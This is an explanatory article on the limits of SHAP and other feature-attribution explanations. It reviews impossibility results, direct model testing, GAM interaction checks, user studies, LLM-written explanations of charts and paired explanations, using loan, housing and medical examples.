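This result describes the worst case. Training might produce simpler models than the theorem allows for, and SHAP values might then be a useful guide, but the theorem means a developer can't assume so without knowing more about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time, given a suitable baseline.

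They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. In one task, they used attribution scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would give the higher output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME, which describe the model's behaviour near a single case, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method performed close to random guessing.

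That task may make SHAP look worse than it would be for a careful reader. The researchers' rule treated a high score as a reason to raise the feature, whether its value was above or below average. This rule often fails even in a linear model, because a below-average income gets a negative SHAP value when more income would help. Someone who took the average into account could do better if the network was nearly linear. But SHAP was also close to guessing on their other task, where this objection doesn't apply because only the size of the score was used to predict whether the output was sensitive to the feature.

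Experts also read too much into SHAP values in published papers. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* paper on eligibility criteria for cancer trials, which concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. This does not follow, because a criterion with a value near zero can still have a large effect.

### Running the model instead

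A developer who wants to know what a balance of $5,000 would do can enter it and read off the score. Checking a whole range of values takes more runs, since the output could have a spike between two of the values tried. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs are enough if there is a limit, L, on how steeply the output can change. With n random trials within a distance δ of the current value, the chance of detecting a response of size ε is at least

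1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, the feature can change by 5%, and the developer cares about output changes of 1%, five trials give a 92% chance of detecting a response. The method never reports a response when there is none.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several features may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels in a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of success requires about 20,000 runs. These could be done quickly on a small loan model, but a large image model would need much more computing time.

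Direct tests also need access to the model, which a sales representative with a printed chart doesn't have. Like SHAP values, they describe only the model, so they don't show whether saving more makes an applicant more likely to repay.

### Checking for interactions

Before relying on SHAP, a developer can check how much the model depends on interactions between features. SHAP divides the effect of each interaction equally among the features involved, so a reader can't recover that effect from the bars in a SHAP plot. Enouen and Liu (2025) proved in *INSTASHAP* that SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if none of the models contains interactions.

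As a practical check, they propose training a GAM, a model with one curve per feature, on the same data. If the GAM is as accurate as the original model, or can reproduce its predictions, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it falls well short, the developer should be wary. GAMs do well on many tabular datasets, sometimes with a few added terms for pairs of features. They are much less accurate than other models on images and text, so the check gives little support for using SHAP there.

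Two models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people, so checking whether a simple model reproduces the original model's predictions is a stricter test than comparing their accuracy. Correlated features cause another problem. Enouen and Liu prove that when features are correlated and SHAP uses the conditional rule for absent features, a GAM can represent some models that SHAP cannot fully describe.

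Even when a model passes the check, a developer also can't tell from one bar which way to change a feature. Models A and B would pass because they have only one feature each and so contain no interactions. Without interactions, each person's bar is a single point on a curve, which doesn't show the slope.

A company whose GAM passes might do better to use the GAM itself, since its curves show directly how the output changes with each feature. The GAM trained on census data in the 2020 study of data scientists comes close to passing, because it was about as accurate as the tree-based model.

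### Fewer features

Models and charts with fewer features are easier to understand, but people don't necessarily make better decisions with them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 lay people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. Both versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in participants' decisions had to come from how the model was presented.

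People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output (forward simulation). But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where its predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates.

Seeing the coefficients even made some mistakes harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who didn't. The researchers suspected information overload. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note that the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference almost disappeared. For the bank, a warning that few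 past applicants resemble the current one might prevent more errors than a shorter chart.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a similar test with SHAP in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They asked 796 novices on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two models would predict New York Airbnb prices more accurately. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The number of features shown in the SHAP charts, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect on people's choices.

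People with SHAP charts chose correctly 61.6% of the time, a small improvement over the 54.8% for people whose bars were random numbers. On a version of the data with extra features, people with random bars chose correctly a surprisingly high 60.2% of the time, while people who saw the coefficients of a simple linear model did so only 46.7% of the time. Those with random bars may have ignored them and compared the models' errors on the listing, which were also on the screen. The better model had the smaller error in six of ten cases.

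Dinu and colleagues use these results to challenge three common assumptions: that simpler models are easier to interpret, that one explanation method suits every dataset and user, and that any explanation is better than none. The linear model's result is a good reason to doubt the third, although the experiment had no group without a chart. The result doesn't show that people misread the bars, because people generally can't tell from a ranking of features which model is more accurate.

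### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn a chart into a few paragraphs of plain English. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) present a Python package that sends SHAP values, a plot and background information to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes a description for the intended reader. They tried it on a model of liver disease with five lay people and two doctors, who rated how understandable the explanations were but didn't take a comprehension test. The lay people's average rating rose from 1.55 out of 5 for the chart alone to 2.64 with a generic description and 3.28 with the package's description. The doctors' ratings rose from 3.25 to 3.9 and 4.2.

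In early trials, the language model sometimes confused the base value with the patient's prediction, so the developers added definitions to its instructions. Even the published sample includes claims that aren't in the chart. It suggests that the patient's level of one liver enzyme "might be in a safer range", but the enzyme's SHAP value of −0.03 shows only that it slightly lowered this prediction relative to the baseline. The sample also mentions alcohol as a possible cause of another high reading. A lay reader could easily mistake this general medical knowledge for part of the prediction model's reasoning.

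Larger studies have appeared in 2026, but they too leave open whether people understand the scores any better. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) compared 128 people's ratings of SHAP, LIME, saliency and other plots with and without text from GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such plots gained most. The study did not measure actual comprehension, and earlier experiments found only a weak link between such ratings and test scores.

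In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people online to predict incomes or school results with the help of GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, and others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. These texts justified the language model's own predictions and did not describe SHAP values, so the result may not carry over to texts that do.

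*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested text based on SHAP values, but with language models in place of human readers. In one task, the models had to judge how large a forecasting error was. They were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had the text. The text did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and it made the models worse at flagging predictions for unusual inputs. The same tests are worth running on people, who may react differently.

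Good writing is also poor evidence that an explanation describes the model. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) compared 660 explanations written by language models, some with SHAP or LIME scores and some without. The language models wrote coherent explanations from the context alone, and adding the scores improved only how relevant an explanation would seem to an expert. A reader convinced by such an explanation may have learned what usually drives energy use or loan defaults without learning anything about the model being explained.

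The best evidence of actual comprehension that Marusich and colleagues cite is a 2025 study of XAIstories, which turns SHAP values into short narratives. They report that readers understood the model's reasoning much better from the narratives than from the raw SHAP output. This result is encouraging for questions that SHAP values can answer.

For other questions, the quality of the writing makes no difference. The impossibility theorem covers every rule for interpreting attribution scores, including any that a language model uses. Newer language models may confuse the base value with the prediction less often than GPT-4o did, but they can't infer the effect of a higher balance from the SHAP values either. They can find that effect by running the loan model. The chatbot in the 2026 experiment on explaining a chart's limits did something similar by supplying a curve that answered the user's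 question.

### Pairing explanations

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose choosing a second explanation to fill the gaps in the first. They doubt that a list of limitations would be enough, because any explanation leaves out too much to list and readers would still not have that information.

The designer starts by writing down what an explanation shows, what it leaves out and which omissions people are most likely to fill in wrongly. The second explanation should supply that missing information without repeating much of the first. The two also need to share something, such as the same patient and the same features, so that people can connect them. A global ranking of features would pair poorly with a counterfactual about one patient, because people may not see how they relate.

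One of their examples is a model that predicts heart attack risk. An attribution chart shows cholesterol as the largest factor, and a reader may conclude that lowering it is enough to reduce the predicted risk. A counterfactual shows that the smallest change that would produce a more favorable prediction is somewhat lower blood pressure together with more exercise. Someone who saw only the counterfactual might think blood pressure and exercise mattered most, but the attribution chart shows that cholesterol did.

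But these two explanations do not answer the reader's original question. The counterfactual gives the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and lowering cholesterol alone might also alter it. Checking this requires running the model with a lower cholesterol value or plotting its prediction against cholesterol. Neither explanation shows what would happen to the patient's heart.

The proposal didn't include a user study, and the team's 2026 results are mixed. Their interviewees tended to stick to one explanation even when shown three side by side, but people in the online experiment benefited from a second explanation when a chatbot also told them what the first couldn't show. Pairing therefore seems more promising if people learn why they need the second explanation.

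### When a simple chart is enough

Complete explanations can be too hard to read to replace simple ones. Xuan and colleagues' participants read the model architecture correctly only half the time, although it described the model completely. They did far better with feature importance, and best with the decision surface, which shows how the prediction changes as two features vary. A chart designed to answer a what-if question can therefore still be easy to read.

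A SHAP chart is enough for some jobs too. Suppose the bank has decided that its model must not use postcodes. If exact SHAP values under the interventional rule give an applicant's postcode anything other than zero, the model uses postcodes. The developer can establish this without knowing how a different postcode would change the model's output. A value of zero, however, would not prove that the model ignores postcodes. Similarly, the engineers with the driver videos needed only a heatmap to see that their raised-cheek detector was relying on the mouth.

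How much detail an explanation needs also depends on who is asking. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that a short narrative may satisfy some people, while others, such as auditors, need rigorous detail. It describes a rejected loan applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when $200 more income would have secured approval. The applicant needs only a sentence saying so, which the bank can check by running the model once with the extra $200.
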